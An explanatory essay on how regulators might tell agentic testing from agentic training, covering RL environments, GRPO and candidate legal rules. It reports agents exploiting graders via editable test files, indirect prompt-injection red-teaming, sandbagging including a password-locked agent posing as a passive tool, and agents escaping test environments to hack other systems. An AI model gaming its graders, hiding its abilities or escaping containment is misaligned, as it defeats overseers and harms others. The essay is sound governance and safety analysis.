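# Telling agentic testing from agentic training when both use the same environments

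## How one environment serves testing, red-teaming and training

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly running a command or calling a tool, reading the output, and choosing its next action. Developers run agents inside *environments*, software packages that contain tasks, the tools for working on them, and a program that scores the result. Developers can use an environment to measure what a model can do, to attack the model in search of flaws, or to train it. Training changes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that make up the model, while testing leaves them unchanged.

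Some researchers want AI to remain a tool under human direction. A law with that aim would have to permit agentic tests, which run a model in an environment to measure or attack it, and forbid agentic training, which makes a model better at pursuing goals through many actions of its own. Developers use the same environments for both, which makes such a law harder to draft and enforce.

### Why a ban on agents still needs tests of agents

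In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) used the name "Tool AI" for systems that people can direct and control, as opposed to systems that rival or replace them. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. The Go program AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow, an auction bidding bot acts on its own but can do little else, and a small language model is general but weak. Aguirre would allow all of these, but he wants governments to keep out systems that score high on all three properties, through caps on computation, strict liability for developers, and licences that depend on audits and safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe). A developer could escape the strictest liability by showing that a system is small, weak, narrow or "passive". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen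 and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar design, a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true and would have no goals to act on.

A tool-only regime would turn this thinking into a general rule that allows AI tools and forbids building autonomous general agents. No such regime exists. It would differ from Aguirre's scheme, which relies more on compute caps, liability and licences than on banning any training method. His scheme also leaves self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, under existing rules. The tool-only ban would mainly affect reinforcement learning, the usual method of agentic training, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

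A regime against agents could not simply remove the environments along with the training, because it would need them to test whether a model is passive. A model can look passive in a chat window because nobody has connected it to anything. NVIDIA's documentation page *Environments* defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools, carries out its actions and returns the results. The simplest harness just calls the model in a loop until the task is complete, so anyone who can query a model can write one.

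Aguirre acknowledges in his proposal that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could make the Scientist AI they propose autonomous by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, having outside software execute the answers, and feeding the new observations back in. They add that even a language model not tuned to pursue goals can act in a goal-directed way with suitable scaffolding.

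A developer who sells a model as a tool is making a claim about how it behaves when someone attaches a harness, and the direct way to check that claim is to attach one and observe the model. If the regime forbade this test, customers would be the first to run the model in a harness.

### The parts of an environment

NVIDIA divides an environment into four parts, which do not include the model. The first is a set of tasks, each with a prompt and usually some information hidden from the model, such as the expected answer. The second is the harness. The third is a grader (NVIDIA calls it a "verifier"), which gives each attempt a score, typically between 0 and 1. It may compare answers, run tests, inspect the final contents of a database, or use another language model to judge the attempt. The fourth is state, meaning the files, databases or game boards that change as the agent acts. Every attempt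 starts from a clean state, so its score reflects only what the agent did in that attempt.

A coding task shows how the parts work together. *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 post from Prime Intellect, a company that publishes open software for training agents, describes how it sets up such tasks. Many come from real open-source projects and include a bug report, the code before the fix, and the tests that came with the fix.

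A run is one attempt by a model at one task. It begins when the software starts a sandbox (an isolated container) from a stored image and resets the code to the right version. The harness sends the model the problem description and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, and the harness runs it in the sandbox and sends back the output. This repeats, perhaps for dozens of turns, until the model replies without calling a tool or reaches a turn limit. The software then saves the model's changes to the code. The grader adds the tests to the sandbox only after this, then runs them. The run scores 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise.

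The software also keeps a transcript during the run. Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1* describes a version of the company's system in which a relay server sits between the harness and the machines that run the model. The server passes along each request and records the exchange. The resulting file contains what the model read, wrote and did, together with the score.

The tests arrive late as a precaution, because the agent works in the same container as the grading machinery. Prime Intellect reports that agents in its own training runs have exploited whatever opening remained, such as a test file they could edit or a leaked answer. It also checks that each task's known repair passes the tests and that the untouched code fails them. In one collection, ScaleSWE, 17,202 of 20,181 tasks passed these checks. Even so, a test may require a particular error message and reject a different repair that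 works just as well.

Mistakes of this sort distort both test results and training. A grader that scores good work as 0 makes the model look weaker than it is in a test, and in training it pushes the weights away from good work. A developer therefore has the same reasons to build careful graders and secure sandboxes for either purpose, so an inspector (whoever checks compliance, whether a regulator, a treaty body or a hired auditor) cannot tell from their quality which purpose they serve.

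### From scores to new weights

Reinforcement learning wraps a loop around runs like the one above. Prime Intellect splits the work among three components: inference machines, which run the model; an orchestrator, which hands out tasks and collects scores; and a trainer, which changes the weights. NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym Integration* documents much the same sequence for its own software:

1. The trainer sends its current weights to the inference machines. NVIDIA's term for this is "refit".
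2. The software picks a batch of tasks and starts several runs of each.
3. The environment carries out the runs and returns a score for each, along with a record of the exact tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and the probability the model gave to each token it produced.
4. The software groups the runs by task and compares each score with the others in its group.
5. The trainer works out from these comparisons how to change the weights, and changes them.
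6. The new weights go to the inference machines, and the next step begins.

NVIDIA's contributor guide, *Add a New Environment*, gives 64 tasks per training step and 16 runs per task as typical, or 1,024 runs for each weight update. Prime Intellect's system produces runs for one step while the trainer is still processing the previous one, so a long run can begin under one version of the weights and end under another.

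Step 4 is where a score becomes a lesson. Both companies use a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. In its usual form, each run gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (score of the run − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The comparison is fair only if all runs in the group face the same situation. *ME-VLM* (2026), a report on training a model that coordinates agents, therefore starts every run of a task from an equivalent snapshot and discards or resets the environment afterwards.

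Suppose a model attempts one task eight times and succeeds twice. The scores are two 1s and six 0s, and their mean is 0.25. A tester would stop there and report a success rate of 25%. (With eight attempts the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so a careful tester would want more of them.)

A trainer takes the same eight scores and goes on. Their standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. The trainer then goes through the tokens that the model wrote. For each one it computes the ratio

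ρ = probability of the token under the current weights ÷ probability when the model wrote it

and adjusts the weights so as to increase ρ times the advantage, with a limit on how far ρ may move in one go. The tokens of the two successful runs become more likely. Those of the six failures become less likely, each with a third of the force. Over many tasks and many steps, the model drifts toward the habits that earn high scores: reading the error message before editing, say, or running the tests before declaring the job done.

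If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. A tester can still report the 0% as a finding. Trainers therefore prefer tasks that the model solves some of the time. For an inspector, a set of such tasks is at most a weak clue that the environment is used for training, because testers also lose interest in tasks that every model passes or every model fails.

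Testing and training can be the same in every step that involves the task, up to the eighth score. Repeated runs don't show that training is happening, since testers also run each task several times to get a steadier estimate. The two differ in how the records are used afterwards. A tester averages the scores and files the transcripts, while a trainer computes an update from the records and sends the changed weights back to the machines that produced the runs.

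Testing and training can leave slightly different records. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, keeps the text of each run for inspection and evaluation but treats the token record as authoritative for training. Similarly, Prime Intellect's relay server passes requests and replies through unaltered in an evaluation, while in training it also stores the token numbers and probabilities needed for the ratio ρ. Finding those token numbers and probabilities in a developer's files would suggest training. But a tester could have another use for them, and whether the software keeps them depends on how it is configured.

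### One package for both, on purpose

None of this overlap is an accident that better engineering might remove. The people who build environments want it and advertise it.

According to the documentation for Verifiers, Prime Intellect's library for building environments, "RL environments and agent evals are the same abstraction". Developers can use one definition of an environment for training, evaluation and producing synthetic data, and the July 2026 release lets them configure it the same way for evaluation and training. Prime Intellect's collection of about 365,000 tasks, offered as "ready for evals and RL training", includes both well-known benchmarks and training material. Terminal-Bench 2, a standard test of 89 command-line tasks, uses the same task format and scoring method as collections of roughly 14,000 tasks built for training. One published job trains an open model on ScaleSWE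 and, as part of that training, periodically evaluates it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real software, to check whether the updates are helping. Training and evaluation share the same six machines over two days.

NVIDIA's library, NeMo Gym, follows the same plan. NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym* lists the wish to "seamlessly transition between evaluation, agent optimization, and training" as one reason to use it. The scores serve as benchmark figures in evaluation and as a reward in training. A sample evaluation in NVIDIA's introduction to the library reports the same result on five questions as both a mean reward of 0.8 and an accuracy of 80%. According to the NVIDIA guide, contributing a training environment takes much the same work as contributing a benchmark, followed by a trial training run.

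Agent optimization, the middle item in that list, is NVIDIA's term for using the scores to rewrite prompts, change tools or manage the model's memory better. This improves the agent without changing the model's weights, so the ban does not cover it if training is defined as changing the weights.

OpenEnv, an open-source project with a similar purpose, has a switch that separates controlled runs from live service, but it doesn't separate training from evaluation, which is the distinction an inspector would need under a tool-only regime. OpenEnv's *Simulation vs Production Mode* explains that an environment can run in two modes. In simulation mode, which is used for both training and evaluation, the outside program can reset the task, submit one action at a time and read the reward. In production mode those controls are removed, and the environment just offers its tools to live users.

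The sample code in OpenEnv's *Concepts* shows how small the remaining difference between testing and training can be. A short loop picks an action, sends it to the environment and receives the result. Only the last line, which passes the reward to a function named "learn", makes the loop training rather than a test.

Environments also move between testing and training over time. The company Turing built Calendar Gym to test how well agents schedule meetings when they can see only part of other people's calendars. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar, and about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), written by OpenEnv's maintainers, cites those results and then presents the environment as an example of the kind of task developers want to train on.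 This progression is natural because a weakness found in testing is worth training away.

Researchers outside the companies also train and test agents in the same environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained and evaluated two small open models in the same five environments, including a simulated web shop and a household where the agent must find and move objects. If the tasks, tools or scoring had changed, comparing the models before and after training would show little about the effect of training.

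It is hard to see what a regulator could leave out of an environment format to make it usable only for testing. A test needs tasks, a harness and a score, and any score can serve as a reward. The regulator could restrict who receives the scores and transcripts, but that would regulate access rather than the software.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws before somebody else does. A common attack on agents is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent obeys it. To try this attack in an environment, developers keep the tools and the sandbox, plant the instruction in what a tool returns, and have the grader check whether the agent followed it.

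In a tool-only regime, red teams would also try to disprove the claim that a model is only a tool, by testing harnesses and prompts that might make it act as an agent. An inspector who could not do this, or have someone else do it, would have to rely on the developer's word for how the model behaves when others use it.

An environment built for attacks can also be used for training. NVIDIA's *Browse Environments*, a catalogue of more than 90 environments, marks the one for indirect prompt injection as a benchmark. NVIDIA's introduction to the library lists training data for the same environment and gives its purpose as teaching models to resist malicious instructions in tool outputs. If an agent resists the attack in two of eight runs, the red team reports a resistance rate of 25%, and a trainer can use the same results to reward each of those two runs with +1.73.

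This creates a problem for a tool-only regime. Training a model to resist hijacking while it uses tools is safety work by any ordinary standard, but it is also reinforcement learning on many-step tasks. Unless the training separates safety from agentic capability, it may improve both. An exemption for safety training would need to address this.

### What possession tells an inspector

An inspector might visit a developer and find a large library of terminal tasks with hidden tests for each, NeMo Gym, and a fleet of sandboxes ready to run the tasks. A developer that only tests its models would own all of these, and so would one that breaks the ban. A finding is evidence of a violation only to the extent that violators are more likely to produce it than other developers are. Here the two likelihoods are close to equal, so owning these things is little evidence of either testing or training.

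The size of a task collection may hint at whether it is used for testing or training. With 500 tasks, a tester can estimate a success rate near 50% to within a standard error of about two percentage points. Training at 64 tasks per step would use all 500 in eight steps. A collection of 80,000 coding tasks therefore suits a trainer better than a tester.

 It is a weak one, though, because these collections are public and anyone can install them with a single command.

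Inspecting the environment also does little to show whether it is being used for testing or training. NeMo Gym needs no graphics processors and holds no model weights. It sends requests to a network address and works with whatever model responds. In the sample evaluation, the address belongs to OpenAI's public service, which gives the tester no access to the weights. In training, it belongs to a server run by NeMo RL, NVIDIA's separate training library. A developer switches from evaluation to training by changing the address and connecting a trainer.

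Finding training software on a developer's premises proves little, because a tool-only regime would still let developers train tools. NVIDIA describes NeMo RL as software for several kinds of training, including imitation of good examples. A developer could lawfully own both the environments for its tests and the training software for its chatbots. It would break the rules by connecting them so that scores from agentic runs reach the training software and changed weights return to the machines that produce the next runs. An inspector has to look for both of these transfers.

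## Writing a rule that permits agentic tests and forbids agentic training

A ban on agentic training could be defined by the developer's purpose, the environment, updates to the model's weights, any later use of the scores and transcripts, or the abilities of the finished model. That choice determines what an inspector must look for and which lawful work the ban stops by mistake.

### Five rules and six cases

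A purpose rule would forbid running or training an agent to make it a better agent. An environment rule would forbid owning or using agentic environments. An update rule would forbid changing any model's weights based on scores from such an environment. A reuse rule would go further and forbid using the scores or transcripts to improve any model in any way. An ability rule would forbid finished models that can work as autonomous general agents, however they were made.

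Six cases show the differences. In the simplest, a developer runs a model with its weights frozen and reports a success rate. A tool-only regime has to allow this. It also has to let a developer test a tool model at every checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) of its permitted training, for instance to show that the model isn't turning into an agent. But if a developer keeps the transcripts of a test and months later trains a model to imitate the successful ones, that is still agentic training, and the regime should forbid it.

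The other cases are harder to judge. A developer may train a tool model lawfully and then use agentic scores to decide which checkpoint to release. A red team may use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it whenever it hijacks a target whose weights stay frozen. A tester may fine-tune (further train) a copy of a model to find out how much someone else could do with it. The red team and the tester are both doing safety work, and both may end up with a more capable agent than they started with.

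| Case | Purpose rule | Environment rule | Update rule | Reuse rule | Ability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with frozen weights | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Depends on the model |
| Keeping transcripts and later training on them | Allows the test; forbids the training if its aim is a better agent | Forbids the runs; allows training on transcripts from elsewhere | Unclear if scores only picked the transcripts | Forbids | Depends on the new model |
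| Choosing between checkpoints by score | Depends on whether the developer wants the safest or the most skilled | Forbids | Allows, since no new update follows | Forbids if the aim is a better model | Depends on the chosen checkpoint |
| Training an attacker against a frozen target | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Depends on the attacker |
| Fine-tuning a copy to reveal its limits | Allows | Forbids | Forbids if scores drive the fine-tuning | Forbids if the fine-tuning uses scores or transcripts | May forbid the copy even if the original is lawful |
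| Testing a tool model at every checkpoint | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Allows until the results change the training | Depends on each checkpoint |

### Banning the environment

A rule that bans the environments themselves is the easiest for an inspector to check, because the inspector only has to find the software. But it also forbids all the tests in the table, so the regime would lose its means of checking that a supposed tool is not an agent. A developer could also evade the rule by deleting a task library before an inspection and reinstalling it afterwards.

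It would be hard to define an environment narrowly enough for a ban. Most professional software projects already contain the bug reports, fixes and tests that Prime Intellect turns into coding tasks, so a ban that covered these materials would reach ordinary software companies. If the ban covered only the packaged product, a developer could evade it by keeping the tasks, the harness and the tests in separate folders. Neither ban would stop a developer from buying transcripts abroad and training on them at home.

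### The case for judging by purpose

The purpose rule does well in the table. It allows the frozen test, the trained attacker and the fine-tuned copy without special exceptions, because in each case the developer wants to learn about a model and doesn't plan to release a better agent. It also covers training methods not yet invented, whereas a law that describes a technique needs amending when the technique changes.

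Lawmakers have regulated dual-use goods by purpose before. Because industry needs some of the substances it has to ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The European Union's AI Act also refers to intention. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025, C(2025) 5045) quote a recital of the Act under which training computation includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment.

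An inspector applying a purpose rule would read test plans, budgets and messages, and interview staff. The developer writes most of those documents, and one run can serve two purposes, as Prime Intellect's SWE-bench Verified evaluations during training do. The purpose can also change after an honest test, because the transcripts stay on disk and someone else may train on them a year later.

The number of runs could help distinguish testing from training, much as quantities help in regulating chemicals. A test of 500 tasks with eight attempts at each takes 4,000 runs, while reinforcement learning with 1,024 runs per update and 1,000 updates takes about a million. A developer who used a million runs and claimed to be testing would need to explain why. The explanation could be innocent, since running the same test on a tool model at 250 checkpoints would also take a million runs. The comparison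 therefore only works if the developer has declared its test plan beforehand.

A rule could also presume a developer's purpose from its conduct. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Under the draft's definitions, on the website If Anyone Builds It, AI development is presumed to be aimed at creating superintelligence if the treaty body has not authorised it and it breaks the treaty's limits. An inspector would then have to prove only the conduct. A tool-only regime could likewise presume that a developer who trained on agentic scores was building an agent, unless the developer had registered the work as a test in advance.

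### Following changes to the weights

An update rule depends on what happens to the model. Under MIRI's treaty definitions, which take this approach, a training run is any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters (its weights) by gradient-based methods or by other forms of search or learning. The listed examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model trains against itself. The definition does not mention the developer's reasons.

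Under this definition, a test on frozen weights is not a training run, however often the developer repeats it. Training an attacker is a training run, and so is fine-tuning a copy of the model to see what it can do. MIRI also defines the "methods used to create frontier models" that its treaty concerns, and excludes methods, such as prompting, that do not change a trained model's parameters. A tool-only regime with the same definitions would let testers improve their prompts as much as they liked.

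Choosing between checkpoints is a borderline case, because the definition covers "other search/learning methods". Picking the best of ten existing checkpoints once is a very short search. But if the developer trains ten new checkpoints from the winner, picks the best of those, and repeats this many times, the scores guide changes to the weights much as they would in reinforcement learning. A drafter could permit a single choice at the end of training and treat repeated selection as training.

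MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither below 10^22. It would not ban agents, and it would preserve access to current AI applications that its drafters consider safe. Its limits concern the scale of training, and agentic training can be small by that measure.

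The Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb for some large language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Suppose a developer trains an existing model with 30 billion parameters for 1,000 updates, with 1,024 runs per update and 20,000 tokens per run. That is about 20 billion tokens, and the formula gives roughly 3.7 × 10^21 operations. Generating the runs adds about a third more, for a total near 5 × 10^21. If the model's original training isn't counted, this is half the amount at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. A tool-only regime therefore couldn't rely on their compute thresholds to catch agentic training.

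Scher and colleagues propose two further measures that would suit a tool-only regime better. They would restrict research into more capable training methods, and inspectors would verify that monitored training uses only approved methods, for example those on a whitelist. A tool-only regime could whitelist imitation of good answers but not reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. The whitelist would need to apply to training that uses fewer than 10^22 operations too.

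To enforce the update rule, an inspector must show what went into an update. Scher and colleagues would begin by establishing whether chips are training new AIs or running existing ones. That is useful, but a tool-only regime permits some training, so the inspector must also trace the data that reached the trainer back to an environment. This is harder when a lawful developer tests every checkpoint, because it repeatedly sends updated weights to machines that run agentic tasks, as in reinforcement learning. The difference is that the scores do not return to the trainer. The rule could require such a developer to keep scores and transcripts on systems that the trainer cannot read.

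The wording "driven by scores" could be read to exclude training on transcripts that were selected by score. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two successes, a developer could skip reinforcement learning and train the model to imitate only what it wrote in the two successful transcripts. This amounts to weighting each success by 1 and each failure by 0. The scores still determine what the model learns, even though they don't enter the calculation of the update. A rule that ignored this kind of imitation would permit a cruder version of the training it bans.

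### Following the scores and transcripts

A reuse rule closes that gap by covering everything anyone later does with the results. The Commission settled a similar question in an annex to its guidelines, which explains how developers should count training computation. The count matters because the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which gives the developer extra duties.

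In the annex, the European Commission replaces the recital's reference to intention with a general rule that developers should count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes any computation that contributes directly to changing the weights. It also includes computation used to generate synthetic data (data that a model wrote) if the public cannot access the data, even for samples that the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find the best ten.

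The Commission does not count "purely diagnostic" work that does not enhance the model's capabilities, such as model evaluations and red-teaming. It also does not count computation that helps only through the lessons humans learn from it, such as computation for an exploratory project that leads to a more efficient training technique.

These provisions treat an agentic test differently from the reuse of its results. Eight test runs add nothing to the total if they only measure the model. If the developer later trains on the two successful transcripts and has not published them, the computation used for all eight runs should be added to the total. The annex is less clear about tests used to choose between checkpoints. The tests began as diagnosis, but a choice based on them may contribute to the released model's capabilities. Fine-tuning a copy only to reveal its limits would probably not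 count toward the released model's total, since that training contributes nothing to the released model.

Two of the Commission's exclusions would create loopholes in a ban. Developers need not count the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, since such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. If a tool-only regime copied the first exclusion, a developer could publish its agentic transcripts and then train on them. Developers also need not count the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's output. A red team's attacker might qualify as an auxiliary model, even though it is itself an agent.

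The exclusions do less harm in the guidelines because the Commission measures the size of a training effort and doesn't forbid any of the activities it counts. It accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. The agentic training in the example above, at 5 × 10^21 operations, would be 0.05% of the 10^25 threshold. A developer could leave it out and stay well within the permitted error.

The exclusion for human lessons, however, is worth copying. Suppose a developer tests a tool model, reads the transcripts and sees that the model starts tasks nobody asked for. Its engineers then change the training data to discourage this. A strict reuse rule would forbid the repair, because test results led to an improvement. To enforce such a rule, an inspector would also have to know what the engineers had concluded from the transcripts. But the exclusion should cover only human lessons. If a developer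 has a language model read the transcripts and write new training examples from them, information passes from one model's runs into another model's weights without any person having to learn anything.

### Judging the finished model

Under a rule based on a model's abilities, an inspector can attach a harness to the model and measure what it can do, without reconstructing how it was trained. The nearest legislative example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It targets superintelligence and certain dangerous abilities, so it is not a tool-only law, but it would raise the same difficulties for testers.

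*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines a system as superintelligent if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, paraphrases the introduced bill's definition without the words about modification, so it is unclear whether the bill kept them.

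Those words would matter a great deal in a tool-only regime, because a developer could release a passive model that customers turn into an agent with a simple harness or a day of fine-tuning. A rule about modification would cover such a model. But "easily" needs a measure, such as a limit on the modifier's computation, money or time. Checking whether a model can be easily modified also means trying to modify it, and a tester who succeeds has made the kind of system that the law forbids.

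The bill would also cover systems that are not superintelligent but show warning signs. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy, even internally, a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. The sponsors have said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their description the ban would reach systems already in use.

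Sanders and Casar's summary mentions no exception for testing, but it proposes an agency that would monitor advanced models for dangerous capabilities throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of those capabilities. Both tasks require someone to possess a model. Unless the law exempts such work, a developer whose test revealed a precursor trait would learn that it already possessed a forbidden system, as would an outside evaluator with a copy, so both would have an incentive to avoid testing. That incentive is weakened by the criminal penalties, which Reason reports would extend to reckless violations, because a prosecutor might call it reckless to build a powerful model without testing it. A drafter could remove the conflict between testing and the ban by giving developers a period in which to report a finding and disable the model without penalty.

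An ability rule also needs a limit that regulators can check by testing. Suppose a regulator forbids models that succeed on more than 50% of a set of agentic tasks, and a model's true rate is 45%. With one attempt at each of 89 tasks, the number in Terminal-Bench 2, the model would exceed the limit by chance about 17% of the time, compared with around 1% for 500 tasks. A better harness can also raise a model's measured ability without changing its weights, so a model that was lawful in January may exceed the limit in June although its developer has done nothing.

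The rule would miss violations too, because a developer could carry out agentic training and perfect the method as long as each resulting model stayed below the limit. It would also forbid a model that became a capable agent through ordinary training on text and code, even if its developer had never used an agentic environment.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a US agency for AI and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposed the bill because he thought its permanent ban restricted research too much. An ability rule is especially restrictive for research, because studying a dangerous trait usually requires a model that has it.

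### Exempting research before release

A research exemption could answer that complaint, but one like the AI Act's would make a tool-only law ineffective. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer can finish all of a model's agentic training before release, so the same exemption would cover most of the activity that the tool-only law was written to stop.

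In late 2026, people began to dispute whether the AI Act's research exemption covers internal tests, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such tests.

The wording gives those lawyers a reasonable argument, since a company that tests an unreleased model is developing it. But in its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly. The term can include using a model for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A company that already used an unreleased model in this way would find it hard to call the model a prototype. The Commission also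 tells companies to notify it when they are developing a model with systemic risk, so it expects some duties to begin before release. The status of a model that its developer only tests remains unsettled. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

For a tool-only regime, an exemption based on whether the weights change would be safer than one based on the release date. A test on frozen weights would then be lawful both before and after release.

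### The rule that is easiest to check

Of the five rules, the environment rule requires the simplest observation, but it forbids the tests that the regime needs. Among the rules that allow those tests, the update rule is the easiest to check. Weight changes happen inside the developer's computers and can leave records showing that they occurred and which data went into them. Under the purpose rule, an inspector has to work out what people intended, and under a full reuse rule, what they learned. The ability rule depends on the quality of the test and the available harness.

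The update rule should cover transcripts as well as scores, to stop developers from training on saved transcripts of successful runs. It might read: no one may change a model's weights using scores or transcripts from agentic runs, or data that a model derived from them, without a licence granted in advance. Frozen tests and tests at every checkpoint would need no licence, and engineers could act on what they learned from them. A single choice between checkpoints would also be lawful, though the regulator could ask developers to declare it.

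The rule would burden researchers who need to train agents in order to study them. They would need a licence to train an attacker for red teaming, to fine-tune a copy of a model on agentic runs for testing, or to train a model to resist malicious instructions while it uses tools. The 2026 study of whether reinforcement learning helps agents generalise would have been unlawful without a licence. Large developers have lawyers who can apply for licences, but a university group might choose another subject instead.

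An exemption for small models would relieve universities, but it would allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years an exemption for training below 10^21 operations would allow models as capable as those that take 2.7 × 10^22 operations to train today. Methods developed on small models may also work on large ones. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly because better algorithms would undermine limits on computation, though they concede that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea".

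A purpose test would be most useful in licensing. An applicant would state why a test needs training, how many runs it requires and what will happen to the trained copy. The regulator could judge these reasons before the work began, and an inspector could later compare the declared number of runs with the actual number. Purpose could also affect the penalty, so that an engineer who loaded the wrong folder of transcripts would face a lighter one than a company that had planned to build an agent. In both cases the inspector could establish the violation from the change to the weights, without first proving intent.

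## Tests that need some training of the model

The update rule lets developers test a model with frozen weights as often as they like. Such a test sets only a lower limit on what the model can do, because the model might do better under other conditions. Evaluators call bringing out this further ability *elicitation*. Better prompts, better tools and more attempts all help without changing the weights. But some of the most reliable methods do change the weights, and for agentic tasks they use the data that requires a licence under the rule.

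### Why a frozen test can understate ability

The simplest cause of underestimating a model is a poor set-up. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions careful prompts and external tools among the many ways to get more out of a finished model. A tester who neglects them will underestimate the model. Testers also have only a few weeks to find a good harness, while customers can look for a better one for as long as they like.

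Trained refusals are another cause. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download, scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score was little evidence of what it knew. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, a company that releases open models, reports that researchers have removed refusals by suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity. A tool model might also refuse agentic work by replying that it can only answer questions. A test with the weights frozen would record this refusal as passivity, but a customer with the weights could train it away.

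The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible causes: a model might do it strategically, a bad actor might train it to fool evaluators, or a developer might cause it by accident in a failed attempt to remove a dangerous skill. A tool-only regime would give developers a new motive to cause sandbagging deliberately. A company could train a capable agent, teach it to act like a passive tool unless the prompt contains a password, and submit it for inspection.

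### Training a model to find its worst case

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become after its release. They imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had expertise in reinforcement learning and a seven-figure dollar budget for computation. They then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's training software.

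The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser on a mixture of public, internal and synthetic questions. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal and a browser and trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden string. They used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also blocked websites that contained solutions.

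The biology scores rose considerably. On the questions the released model refused, the trained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%, but it was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and the absence of refusals. In cybersecurity, the gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and the model solved none of five simulated network attacks without hints. Imitating a stronger model's successful runs, or choosing the best of several proposed actions at each step, added no more than four percentage points.

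Overall, the trained versions scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be under its threshold for high risk. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests, and the company did not release the versions it had trained for them.

The cybersecurity gain may have been small because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive agentic training, and most of its remaining failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. A tool model that had never had such training could gain much more from the same 264 challenges. The experiment doesn't show how much more, so a regulator would still need this kind of test before letting a developer publish the weights.

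Other developers have since adopted the method. Thinking Machines included a fine-tuning study of worst-case abilities in its tests of Inkling, an open model it released in 2026. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before any open-weight release, because a developer who publishes weights in effect releases every variant that others can make from them.

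### Finding abilities that a model hides

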